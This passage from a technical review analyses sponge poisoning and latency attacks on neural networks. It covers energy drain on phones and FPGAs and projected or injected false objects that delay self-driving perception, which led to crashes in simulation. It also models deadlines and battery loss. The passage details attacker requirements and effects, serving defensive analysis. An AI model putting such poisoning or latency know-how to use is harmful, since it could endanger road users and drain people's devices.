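Rounding cannot explain the gap, because the increase would still be at least 18% if each reading in the first row were off by almost a full percentage point. The battery percentage seems to be the less reliable measure. On the newer phone, the clean MobileNetV3 drew 25% more energy than the clean MobileNetV2, yet the battery percentage fell by 16 points for both. The current readings also imply that the clean MobileNetV3 run used about 1,040 of the battery's 4,600 milliampere-hours, which is 23% rather than the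 16% shown by the battery percentage.

The running times are also odd. Poisoning should make a network slower or leave its speed unchanged, but the poisoned MobileNetV3 finished in 37.2 minutes and the clean one in 40.4. The phone's average power was also 11% higher with the poisoned network, so it was probably running at a higher clock speed, perhaps because it started cooler and throttled less. Throttling clearly affected these runs, since power with the clean network fell from 9.3 watts in the first ten passes through the test images to 6.3 watts in the rest.

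Wang and colleagues recorded those first ten passes separately because heat should affect them less. For MobileNetV3 on the newer phone, the strongest poisoning setting raised the energy used in these passes by 3.7%, and the weakest raised it by 2%. The middle setting lowered it by about 15% when calculated from the published power, but by only about 5% when calculated from the published current and voltage. With one run per setting, a difference of a few per cent in either direction could easily be due to chance.

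Wang and colleagues conclude that sponge poisoning is a realistic concern on the newer phone but draw no firm conclusion about the older one. They attribute the difference to the newer processor's accelerators, but their readings do not separate the accelerators' power use from the rest of the phone's. The readings were 6 to 9 watts, and most of that power probably went to other components, given how little Samsung's NPU needs for a much larger network. The experiment shows that a poisoned network can run on an ordinary phone, but it is weak evidence that having fewer zero activations drains the battery.

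### Poisoned networks in a mobile app

Paul and Kourtellis (2023), in *Poster*, report clearer increases, though they call their results preliminary. They imagine a malicious app that has gained full control of the phone's operating system and replaces another app's network with a poisoned one. An attacker with that much control could drain the battery in simpler ways, such as running pointless calculations, but a poisoned network would make the extra energy use appear to come from a legitimate app.

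Researchers trained clean and poisoned versions of MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and converted them to an 8-bit-style compressed format for phones. They then ran each version on at least 2,000 test images on a Samsung S20 and a Nexus 5, repeating every setup 20 times with a full battery and the display off. Poisoning increased inference time by 13% on average and battery drain by 15%. The battery figure is an estimate from Battery Historian, Google's tool for analysing Android's battery records.

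If both averages are right, the phones drew only about 2% more power (1.15/1.13 = 1.02), and nearly all the extra drain came from running for longer. On Wang and colleagues' newer phone, by contrast, power rose and running time fell.

The two groups also disagree about which phones are most at risk. Paul and Kourtellis found the larger effect on the Nexus 5 and only minor differences for MobileNetV2 on the S20, and they conclude that the attack works better on cheaper devices. But the Nexus 5 dates from 2013, years before phone makers began adding NPUs. Its processor could have saved time on zeros only if the software checked for them, and standard programs for running networks on phones generally don't. The slowdown may be real, but lost activation sparsity is not an obvious cause. The phone ran two separately trained and converted networks, and some other difference between them might have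 affected its speed.

Short runs add to the uncertainty about the battery measurements. A phone drawing 3 watts for 100 seconds would use about 1% of a battery the size of the Nexus 5's. A 15% increase would add only 0.15% of a full charge, too little to show in a battery percentage. Longer runs would make the difference easier to detect, and 20 repetitions help, but measurements from an external meter would be far more convincing.

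### Poisoned networks on FPGAs

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture. In a small device, engineers can configure one as an accelerator for a particular network, including circuits that skip or gate zeros. In 2025, researchers reported an attack on FPGAs used in federated learning, where participants train a shared network by sending in updates. A dishonest participant used sponge poisoning and other methods to craft updates that made the shared network consume more power on the honest participants' chips. The system protected the updates to keep participants' data private, which made the dishonest ones harder to spot.

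Power rose by up to 17.41%, inference time by 2.31% and total running time by 4.99%. The 4.75% fall in throughput is the same finding as the longer running time, because 1/1.0499 is 0.9525. If the largest increases in power and running time occurred together, the energy for the same amount of work would have risen by about 23% (1.1741 × 1.0499 = 1.233), which is an upper limit because it combines maximum figures.

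Power rose much more than time, as would be expected if the circuit gates zeros instead of skipping them. The same pattern would be expected if the circuit performed the same operations on numbers with more changing bits, since much of a chip's power goes into switching wires between 0 and 1. In that case, the attack would not depend on zero-skipping. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the number of zero activations before and after the attack. The percentage may also be an estimate rather than a measurement, because engineers often use design software to estimate an FPGA's power from how often its signals switch.

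The result does add evidence from federated learning itself, which Cinà and colleagues had not tested.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

The sparsity attacks described so far were experiments on networks, simulators and devices that the researchers controlled. None of them drained a stranger's phone or slowed a car on the road.

A real attack would be hard to recognise. Draining a phone's battery 15% faster would shorten a ten-hour battery life to about 8 hours and 40 minutes. An ageing battery, a weak mobile signal or a harmless software update can have the same effect, and the poisoned network still gives the expected answers. An investigator would have to run the suspect network and a clean copy on the same device, alternating between them so that temperature affected both equally, and measure the power and count the zero activations in each layer. Without the count, even a clear increase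 in energy use could have some other cause, as the results from the Nexus 5 suggest.

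## What delayed perception does in driving simulators and test vehicles

Several research groups have delayed the vision software of self-driving systems, sometimes by several seconds, and some have tested what such delays do to a simulated car. The attacks flood the software with false objects, through altered pictures or messages from another car, so that the steps after the neural network take longer. None of the delays came from reduced activation sparsity, so the experiments are evidence of what delay does to a vehicle, but not of how much delay a sparsity attack can cause. In Müller and Quiring's tests, even a picture that left no zero activations would have multiplied a classifier's work by at most 2.52, while some of the attacks below multiply the running time by more than 50.

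*SlowTrack* does not target the neural network itself. Ma, Wang and colleagues argue that the network's input always has the same size and that most of a detector's activations are already non-zero for most pictures. This fits the earlier point that many YOLO detectors use SiLU, which leaves almost no zeros to remove.

### Why false objects take time

A detector proposes many boxes, often several around the same object. Non-maximum suppression discards the boxes with low confidence, picks the most confident of the rest and removes every box that overlaps it too much. It then repeats this with the next most confident box. If the boxes hardly overlap, none is removed at this stage, and the procedure compares every box with every other. For n boxes, that takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so 101 boxes need 5,050 and 19,000 boxes need about 180 million.

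The tracking step then matches the remaining boxes to objects from earlier frames. It compares each new box with each object on a stored list and looks for the best overall pairing. An object that disappears stays on the list for a number of frames because it may only be hidden, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. False objects can therefore accumulate. *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the worst-case computation for tracking as K · M² for K new boxes and M stored objects, so doubling both multiplies the computation by eight. Detectors usually limit K, but M can keep growing over many frames. On ordinary driving videos, the list held 26 objects on average, and digital attacks increased this to about 2,700.

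These formulas describe how the amount of computation grows, but they don't give the running time in seconds. Gu and colleagues note that the running time of non-maximum suppression also depends on confidence thresholds, limits on the number of boxes, and whether the code performs many comparisons at once.

### How long the delays were

Ma and colleagues tested SlowTrack, a digital attack, by making small changes to the frames of stored videos and running the altered videos through four combinations of detector and tracker on three graphics processors. On average, the attack added 453.8 times the normal tracking time and 28.4 times the normal time for the whole camera pipeline. Most of the tracking average comes from one tracker, FairMOT, on one of the two video collections. Without those results, the average would be 210 times.

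For SlowPerception, largely the same group projected patterns onto surfaces in parking lots at their institution. They filmed the scenes from the viewpoint of a car making a U-turn or a left turn, then processed the videos on three desktop computers with three trackers. Ma and colleagues report an average delay of 2.5 seconds per frame (their individual results average about 2.4), with a range from 0.8 to 5.7. BoostTrack+ had the longest delays, all above 3 seconds, because it also analyses the appearance of every box. The average was 8.3 seconds when the researchers added the patterns to stored videos digitally, so the attack was much weaker in the physical test.

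In *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, Muller, Song and colleagues also used a projector, but they recorded the scenes with the camera of a real test car. They carried out 34 of these attacks, called DetStorm, in residential and commercial areas, 15 of them in daytime. A person controlled the car throughout. The researchers measured the delay afterwards by replaying the recordings while the car stood still, which also let them try the same recordings on other processors.

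The delay depended heavily on the hardware. The longest, 8.1 seconds, occurred on a Jetson Nano, a small low-power board. The test car's graphics processor, an RTX 2080 Ti, took 1.79 seconds per frame on average and 3 seconds at most. The newer RTX 3080 took 0.17 seconds on average and 0.56 seconds at most.

The fourth attack targets cars that share sensor data by radio so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. In *CP-FREEZER*, Chenyi Wang, Song and colleagues assumed that an attacker controls one of these cars and sends altered data from its laser scanner. The receiving car combines this with its own data and produces far too many bounding boxes. They tested the attack on a real vehicle's onboard computer, which they called a "vehicle testbed", but they used a benchmark dataset instead of live sensor data, and the vehicle did not drive.

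The paper summarises its result as a slowdown of over 90 times, more than 3 seconds per frame and a 100% success rate, where success means taking more than 1.5 seconds on a frame. Only one of the four programs tested, CoAlign, reached all three figures on the vehicle's computer. Its time per frame rose from 0.05 to 4.08 seconds. Two others took 2.25 and 2.98 seconds. The fourth averaged 1.01 seconds and exceeded 1.5 seconds on only 15% of frames.

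The table compares the four attacks on similar hardware. The first three rows show results for the YOLOv5 detector with SORT, a simple and widely used tracker, on an RTX 2080 Ti. The last row shows results for CoAlign on an RTX 2080 Super. For the two projector attacks, the normal times come from other driving videos.

| Attack | How the false objects got in | Normal time per frame | Time under attack |
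|---|---|---|---|
| SlowTrack | Digital changes to stored videos | 0.02 s | 1.08 s |
| SlowPerception | Patterns projected in parking lots | 0.01 s | 1.38–1.53 s |
| DetStorm | Patterns projected near a test car | 0.06 s | 1.79 s |
| CP-FREEZER | Messages from another car | 0.05 s | 4.08 s |

### Crashes in simulation

To see whether such delays matter, Ma and colleagues added them to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, while it drove a simulated car. In one scenario, another vehicle changes lanes in front of the car. In the other, the two vehicles meet at an intersection with a stop sign. Without an attack, the car never crashed. With SlowTrack's delays, it crashed in 76 of 80 runs, or 95%. (The introduction to the paper gives 70%, but the detailed results support the higher figure.)

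The comparison figure of around 30% combines the crash rates of two older attacks on non-maximum suppression, Phantom Sponges (20% of runs) and Overload (41%). The next table gives the results for SORT, with delays measured on one of the two video collections.

| Attack | Time per frame | Crashes, lane change | Crashes, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Sponges | 0.20 s | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
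| Overload | 0.41 s | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| SlowTrack | 1.08 s | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

More delay led to more crashes, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of each crash rate. If the true rate were 75%, all ten runs would still end in a crash about 6% of the time. Ma and colleagues report a separate crash rate for each of the other three trackers but say they based the simulated delays on SORT, so it is unclear which delays produced those rates.

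The SlowPerception simulations used speeds of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, again with ten runs each. Ma and colleagues set the delay to about 0.94 seconds, the average for the least affected tracker, OC-SORT, rather than the overall average of 2.5 seconds. When another vehicle merged into its lane, the car crashed in 80% of runs at the lowest speed and in all runs at the two higher speeds. In a separate scenario, it ran a stop sign in every run. The reported 97% is the average of the collision and stop-sign violation rates, and the collision rate alone is 93%.

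The same tests included projected versions of Phantom Sponges and SlowTrack, which slowed OC-SORT to only about 0.1 and 0.2 seconds per frame, respectively. Neither caused a collision, but with SlowTrack the car ran the stop sign in two of ten runs at 35 miles per hour. Together, the two sets of simulations suggest that crashes in these scenarios begin at around 0.2 seconds per frame and become very likely at around 1 second.

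Muller and colleagues found a much sharper threshold with Autoware, another open-source driving system, which uses a laser scanner as well as cameras. The simulated car approached an intersection blocked by a stopped vehicle. Whenever the delay reached 0.27 seconds, the camera software froze and never reported the obstacle. In clear weather, the laser scanner detected it at the last moment and the car braked at about 8 metres per second squared, almost twice the maximum US highway authorities consider safe. In rain, the scanner missed the vehicle and the car always crashed. Muller and colleagues do not say how many runs this involved.

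At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels less than 4 metres in 0.27 seconds, so a single late result would rarely cause a crash. The delay was so dangerous because of the freeze. The threshold therefore probably depends on how Autoware handles late pictures, and another system might have a different one. The test also shows that a second sensor can turn a crash into hard braking, but only if it works in the conditions at the time.

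The simulations in *SlowTrack* and *SlowPerception* added the delay but not the false objects, though the driving software might receive both in a real attack. Ma and colleagues note that many false objects could make the car stop before it crashes, and they designed SlowPerception so that few appear in the tracker's output. SlowTrack has no such feature, so its simulated crash rate may be too high. Omitting the false objects would matter less for a sparsity attack, which is meant to leave the output unchanged. If a sparsity attack could cause a one-second delay, these simulations would be a reasonable guide to its effect.

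### What the attacker had to know and control

In all four cases, the attacker had white-box access to the detection model. The three camera attacks did not require detailed knowledge of the tracker, because most trackers manage their lists in similar ways. CP-FREEZER also required the attacker to control a car whose data the victim's software accepts.

The attacker had to know the exact model. Muller and colleagues found that patterns made for one version of YOLOv5 did not slow down a larger or smaller version, or an older YOLO model. Of the patterns they transferred, 63% made real objects disappear from the output, and 16% created at most five false objects. The other 21% created only objects with very low confidence, which the software normally discards. A pattern designed to slow down one detector can therefore still make another less accurate.

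The SlowPerception attack also transferred poorly to detectors it was not made for, although Ma and colleagues describe it as transferable. A pattern made for YOLOv5 left YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 running at 0.02 to 0.03 seconds per frame. A pattern made for all three detectors slowed each of them to more than 3 seconds per frame, but one made for only YOLOv5 and YOLOv4 had almost no effect on YOLOv3. The method helps an attacker who has a short list of possible detectors, but not one who has no access to the model the target uses.

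This limitation matters more for some targets than for others. Xia, Gao and Shi argue in *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems* that an attacker can download the weights if a vehicle runs a publicly documented system, such as Autoware with YOLOv5. Many research vehicles, and perhaps some small robots, run such systems. Cars would be much harder to attack if their manufacturer trained its own detector and kept the weights private, unless someone extracted the weights from a car.

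Projectors add physical limits. Muller and colleagues estimate that at least half of the camera's view must be surfaces that can show the pattern. Open sky can't, so a street lined with buildings suits the attack better than a country road. The pattern must also be bright enough to show up in daylight. At its brightest point, it was on average 81% brighter than its surroundings, so bystanders might well notice it.

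The attacker also has to keep the pattern in the camera's view. Muller and colleagues recorded their scenes from up to 8 metres away, a distance a car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers in 0.6 seconds. They suggest mounting the projector on a vehicle that follows the victim. SlowPerception uses footage of slow turns in parking lots but simulates the resulting delays at 25 to 35 miles per hour. Nobody has shown that a projector could sustain the same delay at those speeds.

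### Tests with much smaller delays

Other measurements of the same kinds of attack found delays of milliseconds, not seconds. When researchers used SlowTrack to alter the whole picture digitally, the SORT tracker took 1.08 seconds per frame on an RTX 2080 Ti. When SlowTrack's patterns were projected in the SlowPerception tests, SORT took less than 0.09 seconds on the same type of processor. SlowTrack spreads its false objects over different regions of the picture, and a projector can reach only some of them.

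Xia and colleagues developed Groundswell, an attack that tries to add false objects without hiding the real ones. It leaves the middle of the picture unchanged because most vehicles and pedestrians appear there. They measured detection and non-maximum suppression, without tracking, on an RTX 3090 and compared their attack with three earlier ones. The tests used stored driving pictures and a time limit of 30 milliseconds per frame.

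| Attack on YOLOv5s | Boxes to compare | Time per frame | Real objects still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 15.2 ms | 100% |
| Groundswell, strongest setting | 19,000 | 41.4 ms | 18% |
| Groundswell, middle setting | 17,300 | 38.4 ms | 38% |
| Groundswell, most cautious setting | 13,000 | 24.0 ms | 64% |
| Overload | 15,400 | 31.0 ms | 5% |
| DetStorm | 19,800 | 41.1 ms | 2% |

Groundswell exceeded the budget at two of these three settings, but not at the one that kept most real objects visible. No attack exceeded it on the newer detectors YOLOv8s and YOLOv11s, partly because they passed along far fewer boxes. Their longest times were 18.8 and 20.9 milliseconds.

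Even the slowest of these results is well below the 0.2 seconds at which simulated crashes began. A budget of 30 milliseconds is strict, since a camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a new picture every 33 milliseconds. Missing that budget shows that the software can no longer keep up with the camera, but it doesn't show that the car is in danger. The other groups set very different limits. Muller and colleagues treat any delay above 0.1 seconds as unsafe, while Chenyi Wang and colleagues require 1.5 seconds, so a delay of half a second would meet only the first threshold.

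Xia and colleagues' figure of 0.04 seconds for DetStorm is hard to reconcile with the average of 0.17 seconds that Muller and colleagues originally reported on an RTX 3080. The original measurement included tracking, which took only about 42% of the time across their experiments. Subtracting that share would leave about 0.1 seconds, still more than twice Xia and colleagues' figure. The faster processor, the different pictures and the code for non-maximum suppression may explain the rest.

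The delay can depend more on the code than on the number of boxes. In the Groundswell test, 19,000 boxes need roughly 36,000 times as many comparisons as 101 boxes, if none drops out along the way, but non-maximum suppression took only 18 times as long (30.7 milliseconds, up from 1.7) because a graphics processor can make many comparisons at once. With CP-FREEZER, about 1,600 boxes, a twelfth as many as in the Groundswell test, occupied CoAlign for 4.08 seconds, more than 130 times as long.

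CoAlign took 1.73 seconds even on an RTX 4090, a faster card than the one in the Groundswell test, so slower hardware does not explain this gap. Each comparison takes more computation because CoAlign's boxes are three-dimensional and can point in any direction. Wang and colleagues also used publicly available research code, which they suspect was poorly matched to one of the other processors they tried. A manufacturer with better code might reduce the delay considerably without changing the detector.

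Faster hardware also helped. On the RTX 4090, CP-FREEZER pushed CoAlign past 1.5 seconds on nearly every frame, but the other three programs exceeded that limit on at most about 1% of frames. Those three still ran many times slower than normal, averaging between 0.48 and 1.29 seconds. If the simulated crashes are a guide, delays of that length could be dangerous.

### Real vehicles and open roads

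DetStorm is the only one of these attacks that researchers carried out around a real self-driving test car and recorded with the car's own camera. A person drove the car along roads, turned, parked and reversed in ordinary surroundings, at times and places with little other traffic, and the local police knew about the tests. These recordings are the closest any of the experiments came to an open road, but the delay appeared only later, when the researchers replayed the recordings in the stationary car, so it never affected the steering or the brakes.

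Every collision in these experiments took place in a simulator. CP-FREEZER was tested on a vehicle's computer, but not in a vehicle in use. Wang and colleagues did not simulate any driving, so it is unknown whether a car would crash or would ignore the late data and rely on its own sensors. The SlowPerception videos show light projected in real parking lots, but they were filmed without a self-driving car. SlowTrack and Groundswell used stored pictures and videos.

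## From lost sparsity to missed deadlines and drained batteries

The simulated crashes began at delays of around 0.2 seconds per frame, and sparsity attacks add much less than that. Krithivasan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that runs VGG16 on Cnvlutin and has 600 milliseconds to detect an obstacle. In that time the chip normally processes nearly 30 frames, or one every 20 milliseconds. If the attack makes each frame take 1.4 times as long, the chip processes only 21, and the network could miss something critical in the frames it doesn't reach.

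Each frame then takes 8 milliseconds longer. At an assumed speed of 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), the car travels 0.24 metres in that time. In the SlowPerception tests, projected false objects delayed each frame by 2.5 seconds on average, during which the same car would travel 75 metres.

The car may not lose any frames. A camera that records 30 frames per second delivers one every 33 milliseconds, so the chip keeps up even if it slows from 20 milliseconds per frame to 28. It would fall behind only if the camera were faster or several cameras shared the chip.

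The 600-millisecond figure comes from a study of human reaction times, reported in MIT News' *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards*. The 49 participants watched very short clips from dashboard cameras. Drivers aged 20 to 25 needed 388 milliseconds to choose how to avoid a hazard, and those aged 55 to 69 needed 605. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2018) propose a limit of 100 milliseconds for self-driving systems in *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving*, because the fastest human actions take 100 to 150. They acknowledge that the actual requirement is still largely undefined. An extra 8 milliseconds is about 1% of the 600-millisecond limit and 8% of the 100-millisecond limit.

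### Delay as stopping distance

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles*, report measurements from self-driving pods and shuttles in commercial service, with a top speed of 20 miles per hour. They calculate the distance a vehicle needs in order to stop as

v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t is the time from sensing an object to the start of braking, and a is the deceleration. At their typical speed of 5.6 metres per second and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, braking alone takes about 4 metres. The computer needs 164 milliseconds on average, and the signal and the brakes add 20, so the vehicle can stop for an object about 5 metres away. In the worst case they measured, the computer took 740 milliseconds and the distance grew to just over 8 metres.

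Detecting objects and estimating their distance takes 77 of the 164 milliseconds. Suppose, in the attacker's favour, that a neural network on a zero-skipping chip did all of this work and that an attack made it take 1.4 times as long. The vehicle would then need 31 milliseconds more and travel 0.17 metres further. Without any attack, the difference between the average and the worst case is already 576 milliseconds, or 3.2 metres. (The real vehicles run these tasks on an ordinary graphics processor, which probably gains nothing from scattered zeros.)

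### When a slower network misses a deadline

A delay of a few milliseconds can still matter if the system was about to miss its deadline anyway. Gu and colleagues give a simple model for this. If the stages of a pipeline run one after another and an attack slows only one of them, the total time is multiplied by

1 + f · (A − 1)

Here f is the share of the pipeline's normal time that the attacked stage takes, and A is the factor by which the attack multiplies that stage's time. If T is the normal time of the whole pipeline and D is the time allowed, the pipeline misses its deadline only if

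A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

A D/T of 1.1 means that the deadline allows 10% more time than the pipeline normally needs. The model also explains why SlowTrack slowed tracking by an average of 453.8 times but the whole pipeline by only 28.4 times. These averages fit the model if tracking normally takes about 6% of the pipeline's total time.

The table applies the model to two invented pipelines. The 100-millisecond deadline comes from Lin and colleagues, and the values of f and D/T are assumptions. The last three rows use the average slowdowns on the simulated Cnvlutin and the ceiling for ResNet-18, which is the slowdown if work is proportional to density and no zeros are left.

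| | Ample slack | Little slack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal time, T | 60 ms | 91 ms |
| Network's share, f | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Deadline divided by normal time, D/T | 1.67 | 1.1 |
| A needed to miss the deadline | 2.3 | 1.14 |
| Total time at A = 1.19 (small changes to the picture) | 66 ms | 103 ms |
| Total time at A = 1.48 (unlimited changes) | 74 ms | 121 ms |
| Total time at A = 1.69 (no zeros left in ResNet-18) | 81 ms | 135 ms |

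No sparsity attack on ResNet-18 can make the first pipeline late. Even if the network took all 60 milliseconds, A would have to exceed 1.67, which is almost the ceiling. DenseNet-161 has a higher ceiling of 2.52, but the most effective images in Müller and Quiring's tests raised its density by a factor of only 1.18. A poisoned network might come closer, but the simulations of sponge poisoning covered only energy use.

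The second pipeline fails under the weakest attack in the table. Its network normally takes 64 milliseconds and has only 9 milliseconds to spare, so the outcome depends more on this slack than on the strength of the attack.

The value of f can be hard to determine. Lin and colleagues found that object detection, tracking and localization (working out where the vehicle is) make up more than 94% of the computation in the driving system they built. But detection and localization run in parallel, so their shares of the computation do not translate directly into shares of the time. In Yu and colleagues' vehicles, localization takes 24 milliseconds and the stage running in parallel takes 77, so localization could take three times as long without delaying the result.

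### Varying times, queues and shared processors

The formula uses a fixed T, but the actual time varies from frame to frame. Suppose a pipeline has a deadline of 100 milliseconds, and its frame times are normally distributed with a mean of 80 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 8. About 0.6% of frames are late. If an attack adds 8 milliseconds to every frame, the average is still 12 milliseconds under the deadline, but 6.7% of frames are late. At ten frames per second, that is a late frame about every 1.5 seconds instead of every 16. For this reason, Lin and colleagues recommend judging a driving system by its slowest frames, such as the slowest one in 10,000, rather than by its average.

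A single late frame may do little harm, because the software can keep following an object it has already detected until the next detection arrives. Several late frames in a row make it rely on old information for longer. If late frames occurred independently in the invented pipeline, three in a row would happen about once every 116 hours of driving without the attack and about once every six minutes with it. Neighbouring frames usually look alike, so in practice late frames would cluster, and long runs would be more common with or without the attack.

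Queues can turn a small slowdown into a long delay. If a camera delivers a frame every 33.3 milliseconds, a network that normally needs 30 milliseconds per frame can keep up. An attack that increases this processing time by 20% raises it to 36 milliseconds, so each new frame waits 2.7 milliseconds longer than the one before. After about 100 frames, or just over three seconds, the wait exceeds 0.27 seconds, the delay at which Autoware's camera software froze in simulations by Muller and colleagues. After ten seconds, it reaches 0.8 seconds.

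This is the most plausible way for a sparsity attack to cause the kind of delay that led to simulated crashes, but it requires a network with almost no time to spare, an attack that affects every frame, and software that processes every frame in order. Software that drops old frames and always takes the newest would process about 28 frames per second instead of 30, and the delay would stay below two frame intervals. No experiment described so far tested a sparsity attack on a driving system with a queue.

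Gu and colleagues describe a related effect in GateDrain, an attack on small devices that send difficult pictures to a larger model in the cloud. The attack lowers the small model's confidence and does not rely on reducing activation sparsity. It raised demand on the cloud service by a factor of 2.16. Because the service was already near capacity, the slowest 1% of ordinary users' requests took 2.3 to 12.8 times as long, depending on how the requests were spread over time.

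Programs that share a processor can also slow each other down. Yu and colleagues found that scene understanding took 120 milliseconds when it shared a graphics processor with localization, but 77 milliseconds after they moved localization to a separate chip. This 43-millisecond difference exceeds the 31 milliseconds that the hypothetical sparsity attack would add on the same vehicle. A network that occupies a shared processor for longer could therefore delay other tasks too, and the formula would underestimate the effect because it assumes that only one stage slows down.

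### Battery life

A device's battery lasts for its stored energy divided by its average power. If inference takes a share g of that power and an attack multiplies the energy of each inference by E, battery life is multiplied by

1 / (1 + g · (E − 1))

If we assume g = 0.3 and use the largest increase reported for sponge poisoning, E = 1.57, battery life is 1/1.171 = 0.854 of normal, or about 15% shorter. A device that normally runs for ten hours would stop after about eight and a half.

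The table shows the loss of battery life for three assumed values of g. The values of E come from simulations. The first is typical of sponge examples on image classifiers, the second is the estimate for slightly altered images run on Cnvlutin, and the third is for a poisoned VGG16.

| Inference's share of power, g | E = 1.03 | E = 1.11 | E = 1.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
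| 0.3 | 0.9% | 3.2% | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 2.1% | 7.1% | 28.5% |

A phone with an efficient accelerator probably belongs near the top of the table. If Samsung's NPU core drew a quarter of a watt, as estimated earlier, and the whole phone drew an assumed 3 watts, g would be 0.08. Even an E of 1.57 would then shorten battery life by only 4.5%. A camera that spends most of its energy on recognising objects would lose much more battery life.

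The formula also assumes that the device performs the same number of inferences per hour as before. This is reasonable for a camera that takes a picture every second, but not for a program that starts each inference as soon as the last one ends, because longer inferences mean fewer of them per hour. If energy and time per inference both rise by 20%, the power doesn't change, so the battery lasts as long as before, but the device processes a sixth fewer pictures.

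### The range of an electric vehicle

Yu and colleagues' vehicles have a 6-kilowatt-hour battery. Driving takes 600 watts on average and the self-driving equipment takes another 175, which shortens the driving time from 10 hours to 7.7. Of those 175 watts, the main computer draws 31 when idle and another 118 when working. If we again assume that all 118 watts go to inference on a zero-skipping chip, an E of 1.11 would add 13 watts and shorten driving time by about 8 minutes per charge. An E of 1.57 would add 67 watts and shorten it by 37 minutes, or 8%.

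These vehicles are slow and light, so the computer uses an unusually large share of the energy. Published power figures for the computers in ordinary cars vary widely. Peltonen (2026), in *From Smarter to Hungrier*, cites 70 to 150 watts for Tesla's driving computers and 800 to 1,000 watts for robotaxi features, but warns that these figures come from company representatives and industry observers, not independent studies. *Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports more than 1,000 watts for a whole system including its sensors, and almost 2,000 if the manufacturer installs a duplicate for reliability.

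Peltonen estimates that a computer drawing 1,000 watts would add about 5% to an electric car's energy use. This is consistent with a speed of around 100 kilometres per hour, where the computer uses 1 kilowatt-hour per 100 kilometres and driving uses 15 to 20. In slow traffic the computer's share is higher because it runs for longer over the same distance. The table assumes that driving uses 17 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres at either speed and that half of the computer's power goes to inference on zero-skipping hardware.

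| Computer's power | Speed | Range lost at E = 1.11 | Range lost at E = 1.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 W | 100 km/h | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 150 W | 30 km/h | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 W | 100 km/h | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 W | 30 km/h | 0.9% | 4.5% |

In the worst of these cases, a car with a range of 400 kilometres would lose about 6 kilometres at motorway speed, which a driver would hardly notice. The operator of a large robotaxi fleet in a city might notice a loss of 4.5%, but only if someone had poisoned the network in every car.

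### Heat

Cooling the computer also takes energy. Lin and colleagues conclude that the cooling needed to keep the passenger cabin at a tolerable temperature almost doubles the computing system's power use. If cooling doubled both the computer's normal power and the extra power from the attack, the largest loss in the table would rise from 4.5% to about 7.4%. Smaller computers may not need this much cooling. Yu and colleagues kept theirs under 200 watts and report no heat problems with conventional cooling, such as fans, at outside temperatures from −20 to +40 °C.

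Heat causes a delay only when a chip gets hot enough to throttle. The difference between a chip's temperature and that of the surrounding air is roughly proportional to the chip's power. Suppose a chip normally runs 45 °C above the surrounding air, and an attack raises its power by 10%. It then runs 49.5 °C above the air, so in 40 °C air it reaches 89.5 °C instead of 85 °C. This would slow a chip that starts to throttle at 87 °C, but not one that starts at 95 °C.

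Once a chip has reached its power limit, an inference that needs 1.2 times as much energy can take up to 1.2 times as long. This applies even to a chip that saves energy but not time on zeros and normally runs at the same speed for every picture. The slowdown is usually smaller, because the chip slows its clock to stay within the limit and needs less energy per operation at the lower speed.

There is little direct evidence that sparsity attacks cause throttling. In phone tests by Zijian Wang and colleagues, even a clean network caused throttling. The poisoned MobileNetV3 also finished sooner than the clean one, though worse throttling should have made it slower. None of the experiments on vehicle computers measured the heat from lost sparsity.

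### The cost of designing for the worst case

A manufacturer can prevent lost sparsity from causing missed deadlines by allowing enough time for dense execution. In the pipeline with little slack, where the network takes 70% of the time, the deadline formula shows that an A of 1.69 multiplies the total time by 1.48. To guarantee a result within 100 milliseconds, the pipeline would therefore have to process an ordinary picture in at most 67 milliseconds, whereas the original design allowed 91. The manufacturer needs a faster chip or a smaller network to meet that limit, although hardly any picture will use the extra time.

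The chip can still save energy by skipping zeros, but an attacker can remove that saving, so the battery and cooling need spare capacity as well. Switching off zero-skipping would remove this uncertainty, but the clean VGG16 for faces would then use 59% more energy on every picture, whether or not anyone attacks. That is slightly more than the 57% that sponge poisoning adds.

Spare hardware also uses energy. Yu and colleagues calculate that a second server in their vehicle would draw 31 watts when idle and shorten the driving time by 18 minutes, which would reduce daily revenue by 3% at one tourist site in Japan. The hypothetical attack through small changes to the picture would shorten the same vehicle's driving time by 8 minutes per charge. The extra server would therefore not be worth installing on energy grounds alone, and only the danger of a late result could justify it.

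Some networks can't reach full activation density. Shumailov and colleagues calculated a maximum of 0.811 for DenseNet-161, for example. Such a limit holds for every possible input, so a manufacturer could plan for it instead of for full density, after working out what it means for each layer's computation. The slowest picture that an attack finds doesn't establish a limit of this kind. Gu and colleagues point out that an observed maximum is not a bound on the worst case, and that finding one requires analyzing the permitted inputs, the software and how the system schedules its tasks.

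## How the consequences differ from those of attacks on accuracy

If a manufacturer sets aside enough time and power for dense execution, no sparsity attack can use more than that. There is no comparable limit on the harm from a wrong answer caused by an attack on accuracy.

### One pedestrian under two attacks

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour when a pedestrian steps into the road 30 metres ahead. The car normally starts to brake 0.2 seconds after she comes into view and then decelerates at 7 metres per second squared. The table gives four versions of what happens next. The sparsity attack makes the detector take 28 milliseconds per frame instead of 20, as in the example by Krithivasan and colleagues. The 1.5-second delay is assumed for a different kind of attack, which projects false objects. Such attacks caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds in the SlowPerception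 tests. No sparsity attack has caused a delay close to either of these.

| What happens to the detector | Distance covered before braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
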